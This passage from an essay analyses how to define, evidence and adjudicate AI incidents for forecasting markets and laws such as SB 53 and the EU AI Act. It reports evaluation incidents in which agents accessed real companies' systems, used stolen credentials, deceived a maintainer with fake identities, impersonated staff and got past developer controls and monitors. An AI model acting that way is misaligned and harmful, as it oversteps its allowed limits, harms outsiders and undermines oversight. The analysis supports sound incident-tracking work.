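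A definition can deal with games and demonstrations by excluding effects that stay among people who agreed to take part and systems that their owners put into the exercise. Manifold's 2025 question has a narrower exclusion, for damage to testing equipment, such as a car that crashes in a testing environment. A program applying the broader rule could still misread a news story, but it would have a specific fact to check, which is whether anyone outside the demonstration received the email.

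### Tests that reached real companies

In a *capture-the-flag* test, a model has to break into a fictional computer network and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environments. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

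The AI Incident Database gave each incident its own entry. According to *Incident 1627* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company whose web domain matched that of the fictional target, took login credentials and opened a database containing several hundred rows of real data. This happened in four runs, and each time the model carried on after recognising that the target was probably real. According to *Incident 1628*, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.

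Both events qualify under the AIID's rules because their consequences extended beyond the test. They also qualify under the consent rule, because Anthropic and Irregular had agreed to the tests but the affected companies had not. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed the intrusion.

The consent rule has to refer to particular systems as well as their owners. For example, the AI Incident Database lists a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers during an evaluation. If the server wasn't part of the test, the harm should count even though OpenAI was both the deployer and the victim.

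### Whose failure it was

A definition that counts only the model's own failures would have been hard to apply to these cases, because Anthropic changed its assessment of them. In July 2026, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and they appeared to believe it.

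In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. Researchers had restarted the models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did little to change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The revised account is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate faults in its own models. The independent evaluator METR has also agreed to investigate.

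A judge asking whether the model was at fault could thus have answered "probably not" in July and "yes" in September, though the victims and damage were the same. Even the September findings wouldn't satisfy Manifold's 2025 category for misaligned agents, which requires unambiguous proof that the AI acted maliciously and intentionally in pursuit of goals that neither its user nor its developers intended. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. A definition that requires the model to have hostile aims of its own will miss one that harms strangers by pursuing its assigned task too persistently.

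### Deception without a confirmed victim

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, it had allowed internet access on purpose, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI says it has found no resulting real-world harm.

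The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) repeats AISI's finding of no harm but lists software developers, maintainers and GitHub users as harmed parties. These entries can be consistent because the harmed-parties field also covers people who were nearly harmed. The maintainer's refusal is the kind of outside intervention that makes an event count as near harm. Under the OECD's definition, the attack on the project would be a hazard, unless the judge thinks deceiving and pressuring the maintainer was itself a harm.

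The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol make a much weaker case. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI considered them unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the simulated network. In one, the model made harmful material reachable from the internet, but the set-up didn't work and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. If the event had included only these two actions, an editor would have struggled to show that harm could readily have followed.

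### California's exclusion for evaluations

SB 53 has one reporting trigger that doesn't require harm, and it covers deception. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the trigger applies only when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

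The exclusion is sensible because it avoids discouraging testing. Developers test whether their models will deceive them, and if every positive result were reportable, the companies that tested most would have the worst records.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior". The San Francisco news site Mission Local describes the exclusion more broadly, saying the reporting rules cover incidents that happen outside an evaluation. "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer. The tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI were designed to elicit hacking, so on that reading the exclusion doesn't apply to any of them. The broadcaster KQED drew a similar distinction when it noted that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had been told to hack but not to break into another company's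 servers.

They still don't clearly meet the trigger, for other reasons:

| Case | Was the developer the target of deception? | Was the test designed to elicit that deception? | Does the trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents 1627 and 1628 | No evidence of it; the models attacked outside companies | No | Very probably not |
| AISI's incident | No; the agent deceived outsiders | No | Very probably not |
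| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The models got past OpenAI's controls, but perhaps without deception | No | Doubtful |

The Hugging Face case comes closest, because the models did defeat their own developer's controls. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously a "deceptive technique", and someone would also have to show that it increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's other triggers require death, injury or a catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered the law.

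The word "deceptive" could be hard to apply even with full access to the evidence. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated convinced them too. The statute's phrase "to subvert" suggests that the model must be trying to defeat the monitoring, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it was stating more confidence than it had. Judges could disagree about whether this was deception or self-deception. To avoid that argument, a drafter could ask whether the model's statements were false and whether they caused a control to fail.

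An exclusion based on a test's purpose can also exclude incidents with real victims. The AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations* page describes an October 2026 case in which agents tested by Trajectory Labs were given an impossible task. They probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated employees to ask for information. Epoch reported that the agents accessed nothing private. If the testers made the task impossible to see whether the agents would cheat, the agents did what the test was designed to elicit, but to an organisation outside the test. The consent rule would not exclude the case, though the judge would still have to decide whether the failed attempts were near harm.

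Behaviour that stays inside a test is still worth recording. When Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These runs aren't incidents, because they couldn't hurt anyone outside the simulation. A developer can log them separately, just as it can for attempts that a safeguard catches.

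### Whether to count attacks

Someone who wants to know how much danger AI poses to the public should count attacks. A woman who sends her savings to a scammer with a cloned voice loses the same amount whether or not the voice generator worked as designed. Excluding attacks also gives companies an easy excuse. The trading bot's operator could call the transfer misuse, although tighter limits on transfers might have prevented it. If attacks are excluded, the judge also has to determine intent, which can be impossible when an agent's operator is anonymous, as in the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

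There is good reason to leave attacks out of an incident count meant to show whether AI systems are becoming more reliable. If the number of scam gangs doubled while the voice generator they used stayed the same, the number of incidents could double too, because of more crime rather than worse software. A few cases in which agents hurt strangers without anyone intending it could easily be overlooked in such a total. Even someone who cares only about attacks would need to know how many attempts failed before concluding that systems had become easier to attack.

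Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Building one answer into the definition of an incident is a mistake when the record could support both.

### Separate fields for attacker, safeguard and victim

The AIID has separate fields for developers, deployers and harmed parties, but none for attackers. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a deployer can be anyone who operated the system or intentionally used it. The entry on the trading bot therefore lists both the company behind the bot and the alleged attacker as deployers, and the entry on Claude Opus 4.7 lists the safety testers as deployers. As a result, researchers can't use the deployer field to filter companies from attackers or testers.

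A record could instead state who attacked, which safeguard failed, and who was harmed without having agreed to the risk:

| Case | Attacker | Failed safeguard | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scam with an unrestricted tool | The scammer | None existed | The person who paid |
| Trading bot | An X user, reportedly | Limits on transfers | Whoever owned the tokens |
| User makes a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions | The user | The chatbot's restrictions | None |
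| Freysa | None, since the game invited the attempt | The bot's instructions | None |
| Incident 1627 | None | Network isolation and the model's training | A real company |
| Incident 1628 | None | Network isolation and the model's training | A security company and others |
| AISI's incident | None | The model's training | Nearly harmed: a maintainer and others |

Five of the seven cases have a victim if near harm counts, and this count measures danger to the public. Three of those five have no attacker, so they are the relevant cases for someone studying what AI systems do when nobody is trying to cause harm. Four of the five involve a failed safeguard. This count is probably the most useful to a developer because it includes the trading bot, which an exclusion for misuse might have removed.

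The attacker field should allow "unknown". A judge can then count an event as soon as the harm is clear and fill in the attacker later, which addresses Gomez and colleagues' objection that intent is rarely known at the start.

The safeguard field is the hardest to fill in consistently, because people disagree about which safeguards a system ought to have had. Judges will agree more often if they record only safeguards that existed or that the developer or deployer had publicly promised. But then a company could lower its count of failed safeguards by removing them. The field should therefore include "none existed" as a separate value, and anyone who publishes the number of failed safeguards should publish the number of cases without any safeguard alongside it.

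## Wording the standard of proof and the reasonable-person test

Judges must decide which claims about the event to believe before they can record an attacker, a failed safeguard or a victim. The *standard of proof* states how strong the evidence must be. Existing standards range from requiring only an accusation to requiring a court judgment, and several depend on the word "reasonable", which can refer to different things within one definition.

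### From allegation to court judgment

The AIID's standard, "alleged", is the loosest in common use, but it still excludes some claims. Atherton and McGregor require a source for the essential event, and editors must be able to express any doubt without turning the entry into speculation. They prefer a court filing or a regulator's notice as the source. They accept a firsthand social media post only if it is the sole direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

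A stricter rule requires the press to have credibly reported the event. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* accepts an official report, or an article from a major news organisation that "credibly reports such a finding". If reporters investigate a disaster and conclude that AI was a primary cause, one judge could accept their conclusion as "such a finding", while another could insist that the article describe an official body's finding. The number of articles is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Several outlets covered the gym waitlist, but all had the same direct evidence, a message from the agent.

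US rules for medical devices use two hedges. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer has 30 days to report information that "reasonably suggests" that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. An opinion can be enough. The manufacturer doesn't have to report if it has information that would lead a medically qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, reasonably to conclude that the device did not contribute, but it must keep that information on file. In practice, the manufacturer has to report unless it can show that its device played no part, whereas most definitions of an AI incident require someone to show that the AI system contributed.

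Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its AI system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If somebody died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. "Reasonable likelihood" could mean a one-in-five chance or a chance above one half. In its draft guidance, the European Commission seems to mean the higher figure, since it explains the phrase as "more probable", but the sentence is garbled. On that reading, a provider that puts the chance at 40% would not have to report a non-fatal incident. It would still have to report a death, because a 40% chance is surely enough for it to suspect a link.

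Manifold's question about 2025 requires official confirmation, which is stricter still, but officials sometimes repeat press reports. Australia's cyber-intelligence agency described the gym cancellation as fact, relying on the ABC's story, so a judge who accepts any official statement would treat a press report as confirmation. A definition can prevent this by requiring the official body to have examined the evidence itself.

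The strictest standard is a court's finding. Both sides have usually had a chance to challenge the evidence by then, but many disputes settle first, and a judgment can take years.

This table applies only the evidence part of each rule to the gym case:

| Standard | Error it makes more often | Gym waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | Counts events that did not happen as described | Yes |
| Credibly reported | Misses harm that reporters ignore | Yes, if reporters' own conclusions count |
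| Reasonably suggested | Counts harm that the system did not cause | Yes |
| Reasonable likelihood | Counts too much if it means one in five; more balanced if it means over one half | Probably |
| Officially confirmed | Misses harm that no official investigates | Disputed, since an agency repeated the press account |
| Found by a court | Misses nearly everything that nobody takes to trial | No |

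The strict standards miss some kinds of harm far more than others. Officials routinely investigate fatal crashes, but nobody is likely to investigate a teenager's month of distress involving a chatbot. A total based on official confirmation would make AI incidents look mostly physical, even if psychological harm were more common.

The best standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a real incident is nine times as bad as reporting a false one, a company should report whenever the probability of an incident is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm from reporting (0.9 × 1) equals the expected harm from not reporting (0.1 × 9). Medical device reporting is roughly like this, because a false report creates some paperwork, while a missed one can leave a dangerous product in use. In a forecasting question, a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are about equally bad, so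 "more likely than not" is the natural choice.

The definition should require the whole account to be more likely than not, rather than each element separately. Suppose a judge thinks it 70% likely that the event happened, 70% likely that an AI system caused it, and 70% likely that anybody suffered harm. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Under a rule that tests each element separately, the judge would count this event as an incident even though it probably isn't one.

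The definition should specify both a source and a degree of certainty. "Officially confirmed" specifies only a source. If a coroner writes that a chatbot "may have contributed" to a death, the statement is official, but judges can disagree about whether it confirms anything.

### Three uses of the reasonable-person test

The *reasonable-person test* replaces the opinion of the writer or the victim with the conclusion that an ordinary sensible person would reach. Suppose a definition counts any event that "a reasonable person would regard as an AI incident". A study app's chatbot tells a 15-year-old girl on most evenings for a month that she isn't clever enough for university, and her mother posts screenshots. One judge rejects the case because blunt feedback isn't harm. Another rejects it because the girl had asked for harsh criticism, so the app did nothing wrong. A third thinks the screenshots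 could be fake. All three have applied the test, but to different questions:

- **Harm:** would a reasonable person consider what happened to the girl harmful?
- **Fault:** did the app, or the company behind it, fall short of what a reasonable person would expect?
- **Evidence:** would a reasonable person believe, from the screenshots, that it happened?

Existing rules use the word "reasonable" in all three ways. US harassment law applies it to harm. Atherton and McGregor apply it to fault when they describe a failure as something contrary to the system's task or to "reasonable expectations". The medical device rules apply it to evidence.

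A definition can include more than one of these tests, but each needs its own sentence. For example, one sentence might require that a reasonable person would find the messages degrading. Another might require that the public evidence makes it more likely than not that the app sent them. This wording has no fault condition, so the girl's request for harsh criticism matters only as evidence of how the messages would seem to her.

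### Whose viewpoint the reasonable person takes

A bystander who read the coding agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh might find an angry computer program comical. Someone who uses coding agents might see an embarrassing malfunction. A person in Shambaugh's position, who knows that future employers may search for his name, could reasonably find it threatening. For questions of harm, the reasonable-person test should usually use the victim's position, because the other two have nothing to lose.

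The author then has to decide which of the victim's attributes to give the reasonable person. In the experiments in *How to make a reasonable person*, participants built their reasonable person from the defendant, keeping the defendant's normal attributes. If judges treat victims the same way, they will probably keep the girl's age but may disagree about whether to keep an anxiety disorder. A definition could require judges to keep any attribute that the provider knew about or should expect among its users, such as anxiety among users of a therapy app.

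For questions of evidence, an expert's judgment can be a better standard than an ordinary person's. The device rules use a medically qualified person because few others can tell whether an implant caused an infection. A definition that relies on an agent's activity logs could similarly use a competent software engineer.

### A model from harassment law

US law on workplace harassment has long dealt with harm that builds up from small acts. A leading case is the Supreme Court's *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993). Teresa Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company whose president, Charles Hardy, often insulted her for being a woman and made sexual remarks to her in front of colleagues. When she complained, he apologised and promised to stop, but he started again within weeks. She quit and sued. The trial court called it a close case but ruled against her, partly because it found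 that Hardy's conduct was not severe enough to seriously affect her psychological well-being.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It joined two tests. The objective test is whether a reasonable person would find the working environment hostile or abusive. The subjective test is whether the victim found it so. Harris did not have to prove a psychological injury, because the law applies before harassment "leads to a nervous breakdown". The court told judges to look at all the circumstances, which may include:

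- how frequent the conduct was;
- how severe it was;
- whether it was physically threatening or humiliating, or merely an offensive remark;
- whether it unreasonably interfered with the employee's work.

The effect on the victim's psychological well-being is also relevant, but no single factor is essential.

The test suits AI systems that harm people gradually. Suppose that whenever a woman mentions seeing her friends, a companion chatbot tells her they are laughing at her. It does this 200 times in three months, and she starts turning down invitations but never sees a doctor. No single message would meet a sensible harm threshold, and without a diagnosis or hospital stay, her case would probably not meet the medical criteria in the European Commission's draft. Under a test like the one in *Harris*, a judge would consider all 200 messages together. Because they were frequent and humiliating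 and interfered with her friendships, the case would probably count as an incident if she also found the treatment abusive.

The subjective test works poorly when the harm is a false belief. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spies would fail the test if he were grateful to it, and he may well be, like the misled users in Anthropic's study who rated their conversations favourably. A woman who never learns that a colleague has made a sexual image of her would also fail. A definition could keep the subjective test for distress and drop it for deception and violations of dignity.

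Borrowing the test also drops the requirement that the conduct be discriminatory. Harris's claim concerned sex discrimination, so general rudeness would not have been enough. Under an AI definition, a chatbot that is rude to everybody could meet both tests unless the author sets a higher bar for severity or frequency.

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the decision but doubted that the words "objectively" and "reasonable person" made "abusive" any clearer. The court had listed several factors without saying how much of each was necessary, which in his view left juries virtually unguided. He noted that a negligence claimant must already have suffered harm, whereas here the vague word "abusive" was itself the test of whether there was any harm. Scalia knew of no test more faithful to the statute, but he said juries would have more guidance if interference with work were an absolute requirement.

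This objection is serious for someone writing a resolvable definition, but that person, unlike Scalia, isn't bound by a statute and can make one factor decisive. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion offers a possible deciding factor that doesn't require measurable damage. In her view, a victim need not show that her productivity fell, only that a reasonable person subjected to the same conduct would find, as she did, that it made the job harder. An AI definition could apply the same test to work, study, sleep or relationships. Judges would still disagree about some cases, but they would be answering the same question.

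### How people judge what is reasonable

Legal scholars disagree about what "reasonable" means in judging fault. One account, described by Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, compares costs. A person acts unreasonably by omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the precaution's cost, P the probability of an injury and L the resulting loss. Suppose a confirmation step for an AI agent would cost €5,000 a year, and without it there is a 1% yearly chance of a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €20,000 a year, so omitting the step is unreasonable. Other accounts emphasise fairness between people or the customs of a community. Custom isn't decisive in court, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the judges held that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt new devices.

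Ordinary people don't seem to use the cost formula. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, ran three online experiments to find out what they do instead. In the first, 48 people estimated the reasonable amount of 20 things, such as the calories a person eats in a day or the books a person reads in a year. Tobia compared their mean answers with the average and ideal amounts that people in an earlier study had given for the same things. In the second, 59 people answered the same questions as if they were on a jury. The third used 13 questions closer to real legal disputes and divided 217 people into four groups. Each group estimated either the average, the ideal, the reasonable or the legally reasonable amount.

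| Experiment | People | Items where "reasonable" fell between average and ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyday quantities | 48 | 17 of 20 |
| 2. The same quantities, judged as a juror | 59 | 18 of 20 |
| 3. Legal quantities | 217 | 11 of 13, with or without the legal framing |

Tobia would have expected the reasonable figure to fall by chance between the average and the ideal for about a third of the items. It did fall between them for the delay before a criminal trial, where participants put the average at 17 weeks, the ideal at seven and the legally reasonable delay at ten.

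The evidence that people combine the average and the ideal is weaker in one part of the third experiment. When participants judged what was reasonable without a legal setting, the ideal alone predicted their answers almost as well as both together. The results are also group means, so they don't establish that any two people would give similar answers.

Later work supports the general picture. In four mock-trial experiments by Jaeger (2021), summarised by JD Supra, participants consistently relied more on how other people would have acted than on costs and benefits. Tobia and colleagues surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries and found that the concept of reasonableness has a common core across languages and legal systems. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the evidence counts against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral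 standard. But people who reason the same way can still reach different answers if what is normal differs where they live.

These findings suggest that the test will work badly for conduct that has no settled norm. A judge deciding whether the gym agent behaved reasonably has no obvious average to start from. One judge could compare it with a human assistant, who would be very unlikely to cancel a stranger's place just to see whether the software allowed it. Another could compare it with other AI agents, whose habits few people know, and a third might consider only how an ideal agent would behave. The three judges could reach different verdicts even if they agreed on every fact and on the meaning of "reasonable".

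Once a norm does develop, it can move. In the trial example, the reasonable delay of ten weeks is 30% of the way from the ideal of seven to the average of 17. If the courts slow down until the average is 27 weeks, while the ideal and the 30% stay the same, the reasonable delay becomes 13 weeks, and a 12-week delay that used to be unreasonable becomes acceptable. Similarly, if AI agents routinely tampered with strangers' bookings, judges could come to see this as reasonable and stop counting it as an incident.

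An author can avoid both problems by specifying the comparison in the definition, for example as "what a competent human assistant with the same instructions would have done". Under the definition, judges should also consider only what the developer or user could have known at the time, because people tend to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly.

### A dispute about strictness

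Strong qualifiers meant to exclude weak evidence can make a standard of proof seem impossible to meet. Some options in Manifold's question about AI safety incidents in 2025 required that an incident "can be directly attributed to misaligned agent behavior", and the author added that this must be "unambiguously demonstrated". A commenter, WilliamGunn, combined the two phrases as "directly and unambiguously" and objected that nothing would ever meet such a standard. He wrote that people would learn more from the outcome about the person resolving the question than about AI.

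The author, ProjectVictory, replied that the wording was meant to prevent a "yes" based on speculation or rumours, and that the criteria for misaligned agents were deliberately strict. WilliamGunn answered that traders needed to know whether evidence good enough for most people would be enough, or whether the author wanted a sworn statement from an investigator. He suggested wording such as "Will I believe that...", which would at least have made clear who was judging. ProjectVictory then restated the requirement as official confirmation that AI was directly involved.

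WilliamGunn had the better argument about the wording, although ProjectVictory's aim of excluding rumours was sensible. Excluding them requires a rule about sources, not the certainty that "unambiguously" suggests. "Directly" is a condition on causation, so it can't exclude rumours. Manifold at one point showed probabilities of 38% and 40% for the two options about misaligned agents while the question was open, so traders did not think the standard was impossible to meet. But those figures could reflect a belief that such incidents were fairly likely, or that the author would be lenient.

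This wording would have served both sides better:

> This option resolves "yes" if published evidence makes it more likely than not that, in 2025, an AI agent caused the harm while pursuing a goal that neither its user nor its developers intended. The evidence must have been published by 31 January 2026, either by a government body, a court or the system's developer as findings from its own investigation, or by a news organisation on the attached list that obtained the evidence itself.

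A rumour would not meet the standard of proof because nobody has investigated it or published evidence for it, but good reporting could meet it without a sworn statement. The wording also drops the question's requirement that the agent act "maliciously", since investigators might never be able to establish malice.

A few example cases, with the author's ruling on each, would also have helped. WilliamGunn asked about a man who had used ChatGPT to plan an explosion outside a Trump hotel. ProjectVictory agreed that this was an AI safety incident, said it fitted none of the existing options, and added an option for similar crimes in future. Traders learned more from that answer about how the author would judge cases than they did from the word "unambiguously".

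## Choosing who decides and what happens in a dispute

Even a carefully worded definition leaves hard cases that somebody has to rule on, and AI questions produce many of them. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau guessed around 2024 that a third of the AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and two thirds of those on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to shift his forecast by more than 10%. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that it is risky to leave the adjudicator unnamed.

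The main candidates differ in how independent they are, what they know, and what evidence they can see. These ratings are rough:

| Adjudicator | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Cost | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question's author | Low if the author has money or reputation at stake | Varies | Days | Almost none | Public sources |
| Platform staff | Fairly high | General | Days | Low | Public sources |
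| Expert panel | High if members declare their interests | High | Weeks or months | Many hours of skilled work | Public sources, unless companies cooperate |
| Token holders | Doubtful, since they may also have bets | General | Days | Low | Public sources |
| Court or regulator | High | High on law, mixed on AI | Months or years | Very high | Can demand private records |
| Incident database | Fairly high | High on classification | Weeks or months | None for the user | Public sources |
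| Developer | Low | Highest on its own system | Days to months | Staff time | Its own logs |
| Language model | No bets of its own, but its maker may be involved | Broad but uneven | Minutes | Very low | Web pages it can open |

### The question's author

At the end of 2024, Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, published ten predictions for 2025. People could bet on the last one in the Manifold market *The first real AI safety incident will occur*. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's verdict, even if everyone else disagreed.

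Toews (2025), in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, marked the prediction wrong, so under that rule the market had to resolve "no". He considered a cyberattack in which Claude, used by a Chinese state-sponsored group, hacked into organisations largely by itself, but decided it didn't count because the hackers had set the goals and Claude had done what they wanted. In his view, a true incident required an AI system to act on its own goals against its users' intentions.

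This reading is defensible, but it seems stricter than the original prediction. One of Toews's examples in that prediction was a model that hides its abilities in order to advance "whatever goals it has been given". Someone who bet on "yes" because of that example could reasonably have felt cheated.

People who grade their own predictions have a reason to be generous. Toews doesn't seem to have been, since he marked five of his ten predictions wrong. One was that robotaxis would win a double-digit market share in five US cities, which they did in only three. But he also marked himself right for predicting major progress on AI systems that build better AI systems, while writing that nobody had got this to work yet. Unlike the number of cities, "major progress" left the grade to his judgment.

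ProjectVictory, who later wrote the Manifold question about 2025 with the disputed word "unambiguously", commented that he would gladly have bet this market down to 20% if it had stricter criteria and didn't rely on Toews's assessment. The market stood at 40% at one point, so if he was right, about half of that probability came from uncertainty about the criteria and the grader.

The market's rule was highly resolvable, because anybody could look up one published verdict, but much less valid as a measure of AI safety incidents. It also had no stated fallback in case Toews never published a scorecard. The creator rightly separated betting from judging, saying they might bet in the market because they had no power over how it resolved.

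### Platform staff

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* let only administrators, not question authors, resolve public questions. Administrators who rule on many questions can do so consistently, and they don't have a prediction of their own to defend. Metaculus' *Question checklist* also accepts questions that an outside publication will settle.

Administrators also have little time. The guidelines reject any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. An administrator can look up a company's revenue in that time, but can't read months of chat logs and decide whether a chatbot worsened somebody's delusions.

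Under the guidelines, authors should imagine handing the question to a clairvoyant, who can see the future but still has to know what the words mean. One question the clairvoyant would struggle to answer is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Toews's criterion has the same problem. Naming him as the judge produced an answer but didn't clarify what counts as an AI system's own goal.

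### Expert panels

In 2019, a forecasting group called Parallel Forecast launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of volunteers with technical training in AI who would rule by majority vote on questions that couldn't be settled by looking up a fact. For example, someone might have predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. By 2020 the technology was very probably good enough, but the prediction would fail on a literal reading if nobody had built the program. Experts could judge whether it could have been built. The but-for test also concerns something that never happened, so a panel is a natural choice for disputes over causation.

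The council promised in its form, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, to tell applicants within a week whether it could take a case and when it would rule. The organisers expected each member to spend three hours on a batch of questions, plus two to six hours of overhead, or a total of 25 to 45 hours per batch for five members. Members didn't have to give reasons for their rulings, which saved time but would have left later judges with little to learn from.

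The resolution council seems to have disappeared. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, words many questions in terms of a resolution council's best estimate. It adds that this wording would help only if there were a council willing to do the work, which suggests that its writers didn't think they had one.

A panel is useful when its members will have better evidence or more relevant skills than the people who made the forecasts. That may not be true for one question on the same list, which asks how much risk of human extinction would come from the first training run of a given size. A council could give a number, but it wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

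Metaculus still uses panels on a small scale. It assigns a Resolution Council of one or more people to questions it thinks could be among the top 1% on the site for impact. The question lists the members, and Metaculus can replace anyone who becomes unavailable. This is probably the right scale for panels, given the resources they require.

### A vote of token holders

Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, lets the holders of a crypto token called UMA settle disputes. Polymarket Guide's *The Resolution Process* explains that somebody proposes an outcome, which becomes final unless someone challenges it within two hours. If it is challenged, the token holders vote. DL News explains that they vote in secret and that those who vote against the majority pay a financial penalty.

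In 2025, voters used this process to decide whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, people traded $242 million on "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" In the disputes of 25 and 30 June, about 93% of the voting power supported "no suit yet". In the last dispute, on 4 July, 93% supported "no suit", and the market resolved "no" four days later.

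Such large majorities are weaker evidence than they seem. Because of the penalty, a voter who thinks the president wore a suit but expects the others to disagree will lose money by voting honestly. The percentages also measure tokens, not people, so a few large holders could account for most of the vote. Voters can also talk before casting their secret ballots. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders arguing over outcomes in an online chatroom.

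Critics also worry that large token holders could collude with bettors on ambiguous questions. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of this. But a system with anonymous judges has no good way to enforce conflict-of-interest rules.

A vote can't fix unclear wording. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. The voters could choose an answer, but they couldn't know what each trader had taken "permanent" to mean.

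The two-hour limit is also a problem for AI incidents. It works for events that many people are watching, such as an election. In the gym case, the press reports came months after the cancellation, and the person who lost a place may never have known, so nobody would have been ready to challenge a proposal that nothing had happened.

### Courts and developers

Courts have ruled many times on AI-fabricated material in legal filings, mainly citations of cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of these decisions. A definition that counts these rulings needs very little further judgment. A judge can check whether a cited case exists, and the lawyer who filed the citation usually has to explain where it came from.

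The definition should refer to the court rulings rather than to Charlotin's list, because he has to decide which rulings belong on it. It should also state whether the court must find that an AI system invented the citation, since a lawyer might deny using AI.

Counting rulings still misses some errors. Atherton and McGregor treat a fabricated citation as an incident once it enters a consequential legal process, and they normally date it to the day of the filing. They exclude a private draft that someone corrects in time. A tally of rulings would miss a motion with invented citations that a law firm files but replaces before the judge rules on the matter, although the AIID can count that error.

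Few other AI harms produce such a convenient record. When they don't, a court has a great advantage over a panel of volunteers because only the court can order a company to hand over its logs.

The developer already has the logs. Anthropic found its three test incidents in its own records before the affected organisations it reached had noticed anything, so an outside adjudicator wouldn't have known there was a case to judge. Reporting laws also rely on the developer to make the first decision, because nobody else could make it within a few days.

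A developer that decides whether its own product hurt someone has a conflict of interest, because the answer affects its reputation and legal risk. A sensible compromise is to let the developer's report open a case and have someone else decide it. The adjudicator can give a lot of weight to a developer's admission, because it goes against the developer's interest, and much less to an unsupported denial.

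### Why a database entry is not a ruling

A question can be written to resolve "yes" if the event is listed in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is public and free and whose editors have no stake in the bet. But the AIID records allegations without ruling on them, so an entry establishes only that someone made an allegation that met the editors' standards.

Entries also change. Editors can merge two records of the same event, and they may reclassify or remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. A question could resolve "yes" on Friday because of an entry that editors remove on Monday. Merging records can also change the number of incidents linked to a company without any new event.

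An incident's date can also mislead. It is normally the day of the harm, but the entry may appear months later. If editors can't establish when the harm happened, they may use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the publication of their main source, so harm from 2026 could be dated 2027.

A missing entry is even weaker evidence. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a lack of records doesn't mean a country or sector had no incidents. A question may resolve "no" only because the press didn't cover an incident or editors hadn't got to the report yet.

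Betting also gives traders a new reason to submit incident reports. The AIID accepts reports from the public, so a trader who needs an entry to win can submit a report that might lead to one. This isn't dishonest if the report is accurate, but an editor who has never heard of the bet would then decide who wins it.

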